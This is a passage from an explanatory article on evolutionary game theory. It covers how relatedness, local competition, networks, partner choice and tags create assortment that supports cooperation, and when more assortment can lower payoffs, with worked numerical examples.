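Local competition has a larger effect on the level of cooperation. In Wakano and Lehmann's model, the singular strategy stays at 0.6 whatever the migration rate, because the extra offspring that result from helping a relative compete with the helper's own offspring for the same places, and this cancels the benefit of helping relatives. The population therefore gets only one of the two benefits that Iyer and Killingback found. It avoids the split, which would have lowered its average payoff, but gets no closer to the best common investment of 0.93.

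The same model also limits how far the counterexample with accelerating help applies. If payoffs have only weak effects on fitness, Wakano and Lehmann's condition for selection to favour a split is

π₁₁ + κπ₂₂ + 2(κ + ν)π₁₂ > 0.

κ is relatedness adjusted for local competition, and ν is a measure that depends on relatedness among three individuals. When each generation entirely replaces the last, κ is zero and π₂₂ drops out, leaving π₁₁ + 2νπ₁₂. Since ν is never negative, population structure can make this sum smaller only if π₁₂ is negative. Accelerating help therefore cannot cause a split in such a population, although it might if κ were positive.

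Parvinen, Ohtsuki and Wakano (2017), in *The effect of fecundity derivatives on the condition of evolutionary branching*, also found that for any pairwise game in this kind of population, if branching does not occur under random mixing, it does not occur at any dispersal rate. But they constructed a case in which the number of offspring does not come from a pairwise game and branching occurs only at intermediate dispersal rates.

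These models assume that all patches offer the same conditions. If conditions differ, selection can favour different traits in different patches, and migrants suited to one patch do badly in another. *A general condition for adaptive genetic polymorphism in temporally and spatially heterogeneous environments* (2014) notes that in earlier models of this kind, limited migration and large differences between patches made branching more likely. In its own model, the dispersal rate does not affect whether selection begins to favour a split, but with less dispersal the coexisting types cannot diverge as far.

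## Where does assortment come from, and does it help when cooperators are rare?

Relatives who stay near their birthplace often meet their own type, but they also compete with it, so the same r can have different effects depending on its source. In 1982 Ilan Eshel and Luca Cavalli-Sforza distinguished structural from selective assortment. Structural assortment arises when individuals with different strategies happen to be in different surroundings, for instance because offspring settle near their parents. Selective assortment arises when individuals inspect several potential partners and choose one. The two can combine, as when people choose friends from the neighbourhood where they grew up. *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas* lists sorting by past actions, as in a meritocracy, as another possible source, alongside genetics, preferences and location.

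The source of assortment matters most when cooperators are rare. In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators spread only if r exceeds 1/3, so rare cooperators must still meet one another often enough. Grafen's rule assumes that they do, because it keeps r constant however rare they are. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, consider this probably the rule's main drawback, since it gives even a type with no members a chance r of meeting itself.

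### Kin and neighbours

Among sources of assortment, kinship comes closest to producing a constant r. A full sibling's chance of sharing a rare gene for cooperating is 1/2 whether the gene occurs in one family in a hundred or one in a million. The first carrier of a new mutation has no siblings who share it, because its parents did not have the gene, but its offspring can have siblings who do. The objection to a constant r is therefore weak within families, although it does apply to a single newcomer in a population of strangers.

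Relatives can also end up together without recognising one another. Hamilton suggested in 1964 that in a "viscous" population, where offspring move only a short way from their birthplace, neighbours tend to be relatives, so helping whoever is nearby helps kin. But neighbours also compete, and in 1992 David Sloan Wilson and colleagues found that this competition appeared to cancel the benefit of helping relatives in simulations of a population on a grid. It also cancelled the benefit in Wakano and Lehmann's later model.

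Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, proved the result for a population of many patches with N breeding females each. Helping costs a female c offspring and produces b extra offspring, which the females on her patch share equally, including the helper. A fraction s of all offspring stay on the patch and the rest leave for distant ones. The mothers die, and the offspring on each patch compete for its N breeding places. In an asexual population, an act of help has three effects on the helper's inclusive fitness:

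- The helper loses c offspring of her own, to which her relatedness is 1.
- The patch gains b offspring, to which her average relatedness is R.
- Of the b − c additional offspring, a fraction s stay, and each takes a place from a competitor who is a native of the patch with probability s. The help therefore displaces s²(b − c) natives, to which her relatedness is again R.

The total is

−c + bR − s²(b − c)R.

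Take patches of four females, with 80 per cent of offspring staying at home, b = 3 and c = 1. Two offspring on the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/N, and otherwise they are related only if both mothers are natives, so

R = 1/N + (1 − 1/N)s²R,

which gives R = 0.4808. Without the third effect the total would be 3 × 0.4808 − 1 = 0.442, and help would spread. Competition takes away 0.615, which leaves −0.173, so help disappears.

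Putting the equation for R into the total shows that help spreads only if

b/N > c.

Both s and R have dropped out. A female's share of the benefit she creates must exceed her cost, as it would among strangers. Here her share is 0.75, less than the cost of 1. Taylor obtained the same condition for organisms with two parents. In a donation game, where the helper gets none of the benefit, investment would fall to zero however closely related the neighbours were.

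The cancellation is exact because the extra offspring a neighbour gains from help are as closely related to the helper, on average, as the competitors they displace. The helper's relatedness to another female's offspring on the patch is s²R, or 0.308 in the example. Her relatedness to the displaced competitors is also s²R, an average that includes the strangers displaced by offspring that leave the patch.

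*Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) explains that Hamilton's rule still gives the right answer if relatedness is measured against the individuals with whom the helper's family competes, rather than against the whole population. In the example, this relatedness is (0.4808 − 0.3077)/(1 − 0.3077) = 0.25, which equals 1/N, the helper's own weight in her group, with no contribution from her neighbours.

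### When local competition does not cancel the benefit

The result depends on when individuals help. Suppose two females on a patch have ten offspring each, and these twenty help one another just before they disperse. Taylor finds that helping still spreads if b/N > c, where N is the number of mothers. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping spreads because 3/2 > 1, even though a young helper gets back only 3/20 = 0.15 of what it gives up. Each helper has nine siblings in its group, and they are about to disperse. With the same c, helping after dispersal among twenty adults on the patch would spread only if b exceeded 20.

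The result also doesn't hold for populations that can expand. Where a productive patch can grow, or its surplus can found new patches, extra offspring need not displace their relatives. Hamilton wrote in 1971 that a population structure is "rather hostile to altruism" if it rules out long-range migration and "elastic expansion from vigorous areas". Taylor (1992), in a companion paper, traces the idea of local competition to Hamilton's 1964 work, which credited a 1924 paper by J. B. S. Haldane on sibling competition.

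Individuals may also leave productive groups more readily than unproductive ones. In *The coevolution of cooperation and socially-mediated dispersal*, Prigent and Mullon model the joint evolution of an adult's probability of contributing to a common good and an offspring's probability of dispersing, which can depend on how many adults in its group contributed. In groups of four, each contribution costs the contributor 0.3 and produces a benefit of 1, shared equally. The contributor gets back only 0.25, so contributions disappear if dispersal does not depend on cooperation.

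Contributions can spread, even from a population with none, if offspring are more likely to leave a group with one contributor than a group without any. The extra offspring then compete elsewhere, so relatives keep more of the benefit. This requires no kin recognition, but enough dispersers must die. In simulations with 125 groups, a population in which 5 per cent of dispersers died stayed at full defection. When 85 per cent died, the population switched between full defection and full cooperation and spent more time cooperating. The switches occurred because some dispersal probabilities have no effect while everyone behaves alike. For example, when nobody contributes, the probability of leaving a group with one contributor does not matter, so it drifts at random until it happens to favour cooperation.

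### Networks

On a network, individuals interact only with the neighbours to whom they have links, and often copy strategies from them too. Cooperators then form clusters. In earlier simulations, Iyer and Killingback had found that everyone comes to cooperate in the donation game if b/c exceeds k − 1, where k is the average number of neighbours. Comparing this with the condition r > c/b, Iyer and Killingback infer that the network acts like a degree of assortment of

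r = 1/(k − 1).

With three neighbours r is 1/2, and with eleven it is 1/10. Iyer and Killingback put this value of r into their conditions for the two-strategy snowdrift and sculling games, and the results also agreed with their network simulations of those games. This is better evidence than agreement in the donation game alone, where they had chosen r to fit.

The formula does not hold for every network model. In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues studied a different model, in which everyone has exactly k neighbours, and found that weak selection favours cooperation if b > kc, which corresponds to r = 1/k. With four neighbours, b = 3.5 and c = 1, cooperation would spread under the first formula but not under the second. So r depends on how individuals replace or copy one another, just as it depends on the timing of help on Taylor's patches.

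Researchers can use relatedness to calculate such effects without fitting them to simulations. Grafen (2007) translated one network model into inclusive fitness terms by working out the costs and benefits of each action under weak selection, then the relatedness between individuals. Grafen and Archetti (2008) give formulas for deriving relatedness from the pattern of dispersal, and vice versa, in populations of fixed size where every individual is in an equivalent position.

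A single cooperator on a network has only defectors around it, and loses by helping them. The formula for r applies once copying has produced a cluster of cooperators. Cooperators inside the cluster then interact with other cooperators, however rare cooperation is elsewhere.

### Choosing among candidates

Partner choice requires suitable partners to be available, but they need not be relatives or neighbours. In *Evolution of non-kin cooperation*, Brask, Croft and colleagues (2019) studied whether guppies associate according to how cooperative they are. Izquierdo and colleagues extended a model by Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza in which each player draws k candidates at random from the population and observes their strategies. The player then picks a candidate of its own type if there is one, and otherwise picks at random.

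If a fraction p of the population cooperates, all k candidates are defectors with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. A cooperator therefore meets another cooperator with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A defector meets a cooperator only if all its candidates are cooperators, which has probability pᵏ. The difference between these probabilities is the degree of assortment:

r = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ − pᵏ.

When k = 1, there is no choice and r is zero. For larger k, r is highest when half the population cooperates and falls to zero as either type becomes rare. When cooperators are rare, r is roughly kp.

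Cooperators in the donation game still do better than defectors when rb > c, but r now changes as they spread. With b = 3 and c = 1 the outcomes are:

| Candidates k | r when 1% cooperate | r when 50% cooperate | Share needed for cooperators to grow | Share at which they settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 21% | 79% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 13% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 8% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 4% | 96% |

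With two candidates, a population that starts with 20 per cent cooperators loses them all, while one that starts with 22 per cent ends up with 79 per cent. Looking at more candidates lowers the starting share that cooperators need, but never to zero. Cooperators need 41 candidates each to become more common when they are one in a hundred of the population, and 406 when they are one in a thousand.

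Full cooperation is never stable either. A single defector among cooperators would choose another defector as its partner, but there are none, so it earns 3 while everyone else earns 2. As defectors become more common, they pair with one another more often and their advantage disappears. The loss is small. With k = 2, everyone averages 1.87 at the final mixture, compared with 2 under full cooperation. If r were instead constant at 1/2, cooperators would spread from any starting share and keep out every defector.

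The barrier that cooperators face when rare comes from the donation game, not from partner choice in general. In the two-strategy snowdrift game, shovellers spread when rare even under random mixing. With a cost of 0.8, choosing between two candidates raises their final share from a third to 76 per cent. In the sculling game at the same cost, it lowers the initial share of rowers needed for rowing to spread from 30 to 11 per cent, and full cooperation is then stable.

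The model favors cooperators by assuming that defectors also prefer their own type, even though a defector earns 3 from a cooperator and nothing from another defector. If defectors instead chose cooperators whenever they could, they would meet cooperators exactly as often as cooperators do, so r would be zero and defectors would always earn 1 more, the cost of cooperating. Partner choice sustains cooperation only if cooperators can refuse defectors as well as pick one another. The model cannot represent refusal because it counts only the payoffs from encounters a player initiates.

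### Tags, and who can copy them

Individuals often cannot observe each other's strategies, so they may rely on an observable feature instead, such as a scent, a colour or an accent. Biologists call such a feature a tag. In the extreme case, known as the green-beard effect, a gene gives its carriers both a recognisable feature and a tendency to help others who have it.

Tags can let cooperation spread even when cooperators are rare. Suppose that everyone meets at random, and helpers with green beards help only others with green beards, giving up 1 to provide 3. When one individual in a thousand is such a helper, each averages 0.001 × (3 − 1) = 0.002, while those without beards earn nothing. Helpers give nothing to individuals without beards, so they don't lose out however rare they are. But a defector that grows a green beard receives help and gives none. It averages 0.003, so bearded defectors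 take over and the beard no longer identifies helpers.

Most tag models allow this. *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han, 2025) simulates a snowdrift game in which every tag can occur with any of four strategies: helping everyone, helping only one's own tag, helping only other tags, and helping no one. When the cost of cooperation was low and uninhabitable sites were scattered across the grid or moderately clustered, having more tags reduced the number of individuals who helped only their own tag and increased the number who helped everyone.

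Tags can nevertheless support cooperation if new ones keep appearing. The descendants of a helper with a new tag inherit it and benefit from helping one another until defectors with the same tag arise among them. *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces* (Kroumi, 2026) analyses this process with imperfect recognition. Each individual's phenotype is a position on one or more circular scales, and an offspring's position occasionally moves one step from its parent's. Cooperators help a partner at distance d with probability e^(−αd), where α measures how sharply they discriminate. With α = 1, they always help a partner with an identical phenotype, but help one who is one step away 37 per cent of the time and one who is two steps away 14 per cent of the time.

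Kroumi calculates how large b/c must be for cooperation to be more common than defection in the long run when selection is weak. Sharper discrimination and more scales lower this threshold. The threshold becomes infinite when phenotypes mutate very rarely or very often. If mutation is very rare, almost everyone looks alike, so cooperators help defectors too. If it is very frequent, two individuals who look alike probably do so by coincidence and not because they share a recent ancestor.

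The same pattern appears in a formula by Chen, Chen and Fu (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks*, who study homophily based on two traits at once. In their main model individuals interact only with those who match them on a trait, and they may have a different game and a different strategy for each trait. When selection is weak, the condition for cooperation can be worked out for each trait separately. If strategies mutate very rarely, the threshold is

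(b/c)\* = (ν + 2)/(n − 1) + [n/(n − 1)] × (ν² + 3ν + 3)/[ν(ν + 2)],

where n is the number of phenotypes and ν is the average number of phenotype mutations in as many births as there are individuals in the population. With ν = 1, the threshold is 7.7 for two phenotypes, 5 for three and 2.9 for ten. With ten phenotypes, it depends on ν as follows:

| ν | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold b/c | 17.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 12.5 |

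Chen and colleagues also find that if one trait restricts the other, only the phenotypes that remain possible count towards n. Their appendix extends the model to imperfect homophily, where the chance of interacting falls with the distance between phenotypes.

In both models, similarity is useful because it indicates common descent, so tags produce assortment in much the same way as families do. Tags stop working when they are no longer inherited together with the strategy. Both thresholds describe long-run averages in finite populations under weak selection, where chance can carry a few cooperators past a barrier like the one in the model with k candidates. Meeting a threshold therefore doesn't mean that any particular group of rare cooperators will spread.

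### When the strategy is an amount

Continuous strategies make partner choice harder. Unlike a defector who becomes a full cooperator, an individual who gives 1 per cent more than its neighbours looks just like them. If it chooses partners who seem similar, its extra generosity will go to ordinary residents. This is an inference from models with distinct types, but a simple calculation shows how large the effect could be.

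Suppose that investments in a population follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each individual picks a partner, and the relative likelihood of picking one whose investment differs by d is e^(−d²/2τ²). A small τ means fine discrimination. The average partner of someone who invests more than the population mean then also invests more, by a fraction

r = σ²/(σ² + τ²)

of the difference. This fraction takes the place of r in the selection gradient of the donation game. If investments have a spread of 0.01 and individuals discriminate to within 0.1, r is only 0.01. With B(x) = 2x − x² and C(x) = x², investment would settle at about 0.01, against 0.2 for half siblings. To get r above 1/3, individuals would need to tell apart investments that differ by about 0.014.

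Shared descent avoids this problem because a full sibling of a mutant that gives 1 per cent more inherits the same increase with probability 1/2, whether or not anyone can detect it. This makes the gradual evolution that earlier results describe, with r the same for every small mutation, much more plausible for relatives than for strangers who choose one another by similarity. Partner choice among strangers works better in a population that already varies widely. In the calculation, r rises from 0.01 to 0.5 when the spread of investments increases from 0.01 to 0.1.

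Iyer and Killingback would need an "assortativity kernel" to let individuals avoid their own type. The function e^(−d²/2τ²) is a simple example, since it sets the assortment of each strategy separately. By the calculation above, a continuous model also needs such a kernel whenever assortment depends on individuals noticing differences.

### Ties that reward generosity

Individuals could instead prefer generous partners, whether or not they are generous themselves. Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, study a continuous prisoner's dilemma of this kind. Each individual has a level of cooperation x between 0 and 1. The strength of the tie between two individuals determines how much they interact, and it adjusts so quickly that it always equals the average of their two levels. An individual's payoff from each tie is b times the partner's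 level minus c times its own, all multiplied by the strength of the tie. Individuals gradually move towards the levels of those they have ties with, and move faster towards those with higher payoffs.

Although Russell and colleagues call the network assortative, its ties strengthen with cooperation, not with similarity. Two full cooperators have a tie of strength 1, a cooperator and a defector have a tie of strength 1/2, and two defectors have no tie. If half the population cooperates fully and half not at all, two thirds of a cooperator's interactions are with cooperators, but all of a defector's are. The degree of assortment as defined for the donation game is then −1/3. Cooperators can still do better because they have three times as many interactions and payoffs add up. With b = 5 and c = 1, a cooperator earns 1.75 and a defector 1.25, although the defector earns more than twice as much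 per interaction. The result therefore depends on individuals gaining from extra interactions, and would be different if they had time for only a fixed number.

Popularity rewards even small increases in generosity. Suppose that everyone cooperates at level m, and one individual gives slightly more. Each extra unit costs it c on ties of strength m. It also strengthens each tie by half a unit, and interactions are worth (b − c)m each. The net gain is

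½(b − c)m − cm = ½(b − 3c)m,

which is positive if b > 3c. For example, if b = 5, c = 1 and everyone is at 0.5, each earns 1 per tie, and an individual at 0.6 earns 1.045. If b = 2, it earns 0.22 where the others earn 0.25. The more generous individual does not need to meet anyone like itself, so it does not matter that it is rare or hard to tell apart.

Cooperation is harder to establish when the population starts as a mixture of full cooperators and defectors. Cooperators initially earn more only if their share exceeds c/(b − c), which, for c = 1, is one quarter when b = 5 and one half when b = 3. Russell and colleagues prove that if b is at least 3c and the initial share of cooperators lies between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c), average cooperation never falls. If the share is strictly inside these limits, the population approaches full cooperation as individuals respond more strongly to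 payoffs. Even if payoffs have no influence on copying, an even mixture ends at a cooperation level of 0.61 rather than 0.5, because defectors have few ties, mostly with cooperators, and move towards the cooperators' level faster than cooperators move towards theirs.

If individuals only copy one another, the population converges on a single level no higher than the highest present at the start. Russell and colleagues therefore added random fluctuations to each individual's level. In their simulations, the population first gathers around one level, then drifts upwards as slightly more generous individuals earn more and attract imitators. When b is 3c, it ends up centred on a level of about 0.8. On a network with equal, unchanging ties, the same fluctuations let the population drift to defection.

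When b is below 3c, stronger responses to payoffs reduce cooperation. If β is the strength of that response, the typical level is approximately

1/√(β(3c − b)),

which is 0.32 for b = 2, c = 1 and β = 10. The approximation assumes that the population clusters closely around one level, and it improves as β increases. The proof that a stable distribution exists covers only very strong noise, with a variance above 4 per unit of time on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The simulations used a variance of 0.01, so the evidence for cooperation at realistic levels of noise is numerical.

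Noise also matters when nobody cooperates. All ties then have strength zero, and the gain from slightly more generosity, ½(b − 3c)m, is also zero. A lone individual who cooperates at level x creates ties of strength x/2, but loses payoff on each of them and receives nothing. Random variation across the population raises m, the mean level of cooperation, above zero, so stronger ties bring some benefit.

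## Can more assortment make the outcome worse?

In most of the games so far, individuals earn more when they meet their own type more often, but there are exceptions. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2026), the philosopher Justin Bruner argues that more assortment sometimes stabilises inefficient outcomes that were unattainable with less, despite what Bruner describes as a growing consensus that correlated interaction is the key to efficient outcomes in social dilemmas.

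### When assortment protects a poor outcome

A three-strategy game, constructed for illustration, shows one way more assortment can make the outcome worse. Helpers and exploiters play a donation game in which helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. An efficient type cooperates more productively, but only with its own kind, and does very badly against helpers. Each row of the table gives one type's payoff against each partner.

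| | Helper | Exploiter | Efficient type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Exploiter | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Efficient type | −5 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose everyone is a helper and earns 1. A rare exploiter averages 2(1 − r), which is less than 1 if r is above 1/2. A rare efficient type averages 3r − 5(1 − r), which is less than 1 if r is below 3/4. Helpers therefore resist both only when r is between 1/2 and 3/4. At r = 0.6, the exploiter averages 0.8 and the efficient type −0.2, so everyone remains a helper and earns 1, a third of what they would earn if everyone were the efficient type.

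A population of helpers does worse in the long run when r is between 1/2 and 3/4 than when r is below 1/2. Below r = 1/2, exploiters replace the helpers, and for a while everyone earns nothing. The efficient type then takes over because it earns 1 from each exploiter it meets and 3 from its own kind, and neither of the other types can invade it. Above r = 3/4, the efficient type can invade the helpers directly. Between these values, assortment is strong enough to keep exploiters out but too weak to let the efficient type in. At r = 0.6, the efficient type would spread only if more than a third of the population already belonged to it.

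The harm depends on the efficient type's payoff against exploiters. If it lost 5 to them too, a population with little assortment would be stuck at zero, and protecting the helpers would improve the outcome.

### When unlike partners do best

Assortment can also lower payoffs gradually. Suppose two cooperators earn R = 3 each and two defectors earn P = 0. In a mixed pair, the cooperator earns S = 4 and the defector earns T = 5. Under random mixing, the population settles at two thirds cooperators, and both types earn 3.33 on average.

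More assortment can lower the average payoff. Between r = 0 and r = 0.4, the average payoff is 5(4 − r)/6, so it falls steadily from about 3.33 to 3. Over the same range, assortment reduces the advantage of defecting. A rare defector among cooperators averages 5 at r = 0 but only 3 at r = 0.4, which is what cooperators earn from one another. From r = 0.4 on, everyone cooperates and earns 3.

Ryan, Powers and Watson (2015), in *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, point out that assortment can be detrimental in snowdrift games if S + T is greater than 2R, meaning a mixed pair has a higher total payoff than two cooperators. This condition is necessary for this kind of harm but not sufficient. If S is 2 instead of 4, S + T still exceeds 2R, but assortment raises the average payoff from 2.5 to 3. When individuals cooperate or defect for life, assortment lowers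 the payoff of a stable mixture only if S is greater than R, meaning a cooperator does better with a defector than with another cooperator.

"Cooperate" and "defect" are then misleading names. In *Game Theoretic Treatments of Social Niche Construction*, Tudge (2016) uses the term "division-of-labour games" for games in which a mixture of types earns the most. One example is the slime mould, in which some cells become spores and reproduce, while others become stalk and help the spores to disperse. In Tudge's version, a spore earns 1 with another spore and 1 + b with a stalk cell, and a stalk cell earns nothing. If b = 3, a mixed pair averages 2 per cell and a pair of spores only 1. But because stalk cells earn nothing, cells that are born as stalk disappear whatever the value of r.

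Assortment changes who meets whom as well as how common each type is. Tudge attributes to a 2010 paper by Stark the claim that the right amount of assortment could at least bring about the best mixture, and rejects it for this reason. In the game with T = 5 and S = 4, the best share of cooperators under random mixing is 3/4, which would give everyone 3.38 on average. Assortment of r = 1/7 produces that share but also makes mixed pairs rarer, so the average payoff is 3.21, less than with no assortment.

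Tudge's solution is to let relatives share a genotype that can produce both roles. In the model, one gene sets an individual's probability of cooperating. A second gene sets how strongly a parent makes its offspring copy its role or take the opposite one. Parent and offspring interact with probability r, and otherwise each meets a random member of the population. Related partners then have similar genes but can have different roles. When b = 3, a slime mould genotype that becomes a spore with strangers but divides the two roles with its own clones has an average payoff of 2r + (1 − r) among spores, which is more than the spores' payoff of 1 for any positive r.

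The table gives the average payoff in the game with T = 5 and S = 4 for three kinds of inheritance. Individuals may inherit a fixed role, inherit a probability of cooperating, or take opposite roles when they meet a relative.

| r | Fixed roles | Probability of cooperating | Opposite roles with relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.2 | 3.17 | 3.36 | 3.57 |
| 0.4 | 3.00 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
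| 1 | 3.00 | 3.38 | 4.50 |

The last column depends on both relatedness and the ability to adjust. Without relatedness, Tudge's adjustable genotypes do no better than individuals that inherit a probability. Even with relatedness, Tudge finds that a population of individuals that inherit a probability earns more in some games at intermediate r.

Partner choice can also bring unlike types together. Izquierdo and colleagues allow for negative assortment, in which players look for a partner with a different strategy. In this game both types earn more from an unlike partner. A cooperator earns 4 from a defector and 3 from a cooperator, while a defector earns 5 from a cooperator and nothing from a defector. If each player inspects two candidates and picks an unlike one whenever it can, half the population ends up cooperating and the average payoff is 3.75.

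### Who gains from sorting

More assortment can also make some people worse off without changing the average. Suppose that two partners pool their units, the pool grows by half, and they share it equally. If a person with 10 units meets one with 2, each receives 9. If people pair up with their equals instead, those with 10 receive 15 and those with 2 receive 3, although the total is the same. According to Springer Nature Research Communities' *Partner choice in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, participants with unequal resources and productivity sorted themselves in this way when they could choose their partners, and cooperation among similar people widened their initial differences.

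Assortment can also harm outsiders. Bruner reports, in an abstract on PhilPeople, that tag-based strategies dominate in the prisoner's dilemma under the conditions that favour cooperation, rb > c, and concludes that interventions to promote cooperation will often lead to in-group favouritism as well. A donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.5 shows why. In a population where everyone has the same tag and helps everyone, each individual earns 2. A newcomer with a different tag, who helps only those who share it, earns 2 from its own type and 3 from the residents, so it averages 2.5 and its type spreads. Once that type has taken over, everyone earns 2 again, but nobody helps individuals with a different tag.

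*Assortativity in cognition* studies people who tend to meet others with the same mode of thinking, for instance others who also deliberate. More assortment of this kind can raise cooperation, but its effect on total payoffs varies so much between games that the paper recommends judging it case by case.

### Does more assortment always favour cooperation?

The thresholds given earlier for two strategies hold in very large populations. In a small population, either strategy can reach fixation, where everyone uses it, by chance. *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (Cooney, Allen and Veller, 2015) studies a population of constant size N in which individuals meet according to Grafen's rule. In each period, one individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a member chosen at random. An individual with payoff π has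 fitness e^(wπ), where w is the strength of selection.

Cooney and colleagues define two senses in which assortment can favour cooperation. In the strong sense, a higher r raises the chance that cooperators gain a member, relative to the chance that defectors do, whatever the current mix. In the weak sense, a higher r raises the chance that a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors, relative to the chance that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators.

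The strong sense holds if R ≥ S and T ≥ P, with at least one of them strict. Whatever an individual does, it then does at least as well with a cooperating partner as with a defecting one. Prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts (in which cooperating is the better choice only if the partner also cooperates), ordinary snowdrift games and linear public goods games in groups of any size all qualify. The weak sense requires only that R − S > P − T. The result holds for any strength of selection, whereas an earlier result by Allen and Nowak covered only weak selection.

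Cooney and colleagues give an example that meets only the weak condition: R = 10, S = 1, T = 8 and P = 9. Cooperators prefer to meet cooperators, but defectors also prefer to meet defectors. If more than 90 per cent of the population cooperates, extra assortment helps defectors more than cooperators, because it spares them encounters in which they would earn 8 instead of 9. Below 90 per cent it helps cooperators more. The ratio of the two chances of taking over is

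exp{½w(N − 1)[R − P + S − T + r(R − P − S + T)]}.

With 11 individuals and w = 0.1, this ratio is 0.05 under random mixing, 0.37 at r = 0.5 and 2.7 at r = 1. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, it also equals the time the population spends in full cooperation divided by the time it spends in full defection.

Some dilemmas meet neither condition. Let R = 3, S = 8, T = 4 and P = 0. A cooperator earns 5 more from an unlike partner than from a like one, and a defector earns 4 more. Assortment makes meetings between unlike partners rarer, which hurts cooperators more, so their relative chance of taking over falls as r rises.

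Favouring cooperation can also lower the average payoff. The game with T = 5 and S = 4 meets the weak condition, and also meets the strong one when there are fewer than six individuals. But in a large population, the extra cooperation from assortment lowers the average payoff from 3.33 to 3.

### Small steps and large jumps

Most of these harms disappear when strategies are amounts and evolve in small steps. Suppose that a population has settled at a convergence stable level x\*, where the selection gradient π₁ + rπ₂ is zero. Raising r gives more weight to π₂, the effect on the partner, so x\* moves in whichever direction benefits partners. If everyone moves together, the common payoff changes at the rate π₁ + π₂, which at x\* equals (1 − r)π₂. This has the same sign as π₂, so the move benefits everyone. If g is the common payoff at x\*, then

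dg/dr = (1 − r)π₂²/|D′(x\*)|,

which is never negative. As long as the population stays uniform and follows the same level as r changes, more assortment cannot make it worse off.

The division-of-labour game fits this result. Individuals with an evolving probability of cooperating gain slightly from assortment, while those with fixed roles lose. The harm therefore depends on a large jump between strategies. It could return if a continuous population split into two extreme types, but only if a contributor did better with a non-contributor than with another contributor. In the snowdrift games above, a contributor does better with another contributor.

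*Social dilemmas of sociality due to beneficial and costly contagion* (2022) models a continuous choice of how sociable to be, where contact spreads both good and bad things. As assortment rises, the stable level of sociality moves towards the social optimum, but less than proportionally, so it takes a relatively large amount of assortment to improve the outcome appreciably.

The difference between Cooney and colleagues' two senses also disappears when strategies differ only slightly. If cooperators invest a small amount h more than defectors, R − S and T − P are both approximately hπ₂, so each condition requires only that slightly more investment benefits the partner.

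A trap like that of the helpers can survive, however, because the result for small steps says nothing about better levels further away. Consider a donation game with B(y) = y and C(x) = 2.2x − x², for investments between 0 and 1. The first units cost the most, as when someone has to buy expensive equipment before doing others a small service. If everyone invests 1, each pays 1.2, receives 1 and earns −0.2. It would be better to invest nothing. The selection gradient is

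D(x) = r − 2.2 + 2x.

If r is below 0.2, the gradient is negative at every investment level, so investment falls to zero and the loss ends. If r is above 0.2, a population that starts at full investment stays there. If its investment did fall, the common payoff would first drop to −0.36, at an investment of 0.6, and then rise to zero. With little assortment, investment keeps falling despite this dip because each individual gains by investing less than its neighbours. Exploiters brought the population of helpers through a dip in the same way.

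The two traps differ in whether a large mutation can break them. Helpers resist every other strategy in their game when r is between 1/2 and 3/4, but full investors resist only mutants similar to themselves. At r = 0.5, a mutant that invests less than 0.7 can invade a population of full investors.

These results also assume that strategies spread according to their average payoffs. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* instead studies individuals who compare payoffs with the partner they have just met and imitate the more successful one. In a prisoner's dilemma, defection then wins under every matching rule the paper considers, with or without assortment. Two cooperators earn the same payoff, so neither switches, while a cooperator who meets a defector earns less and imitates the defector. In Iyer and Killingback's simulations, by contrast, individuals compared themselves with someone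 who had played a separate game, so a defector that had met another defector could have the lower payoff.

In the continuous donation and snowdrift games, the partner who invests less earns more from the encounter, and in the commons game the partner who consumes more does. If individuals copy only more successful partners, each change moves the population away from cooperation, even when the steps are small, and any r below 1 only slows this decline.

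## If the degree of assortment can evolve, does it last?

Treating r as fixed means assuming that selection acts on how much individuals invest but not on whom they meet. Yet many heritable traits affect who meets whom. Trees differ in how far they scatter their seeds, birds in when they leave the group they hatched in, and wasps in how many eggs they lay in one host. People can also change the rules by which schools and firms sort them. If r can change, so can the level of cooperation it supports.

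### Voting on who meets whom

Heinrich Nax and Alexandros Rigos, in *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, model a population in which cooperation and assortment change together. A defector earns 1 from a cooperator and 0 from another defector. A cooperator earns R < 1 from another cooperator and S < R from a defector. Cooperators become more common when they earn more than defectors, while everyone votes on whether to raise or lower the degree of assortment, r, which is the same for the whole population.

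Individuals who have just met their own type tend to vote for more assortment if they earned more than the midpoint between the game's best and worst payoffs, and for less if they earned less. Those who have just met the other type do the opposite. The further a payoff is from the midpoint, the more predictable the vote. Nax and Rigos find that the degree of assortment, r, always ends at 0 or 1. They prove this for some of the games and check the others numerically.

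In a snowdrift game, the result depends on whether R is above one half. If R is lower, even two cooperators who meet tend to vote for less assortment. Cooperators who have met defectors may want more, but more assortment makes such meetings rarer, which reduces support for it. If R is higher, cooperators who meet each other vote for more assortment, which leads to more such meetings.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator who meets a defector earns the worst payoff and the defector the best, so their votes cancel out. That leaves pairs of cooperators, who mostly vote for more assortment, and pairs of defectors, who mostly vote for less. Either side can win the vote, so assortment can rise or fall depending on the starting point.

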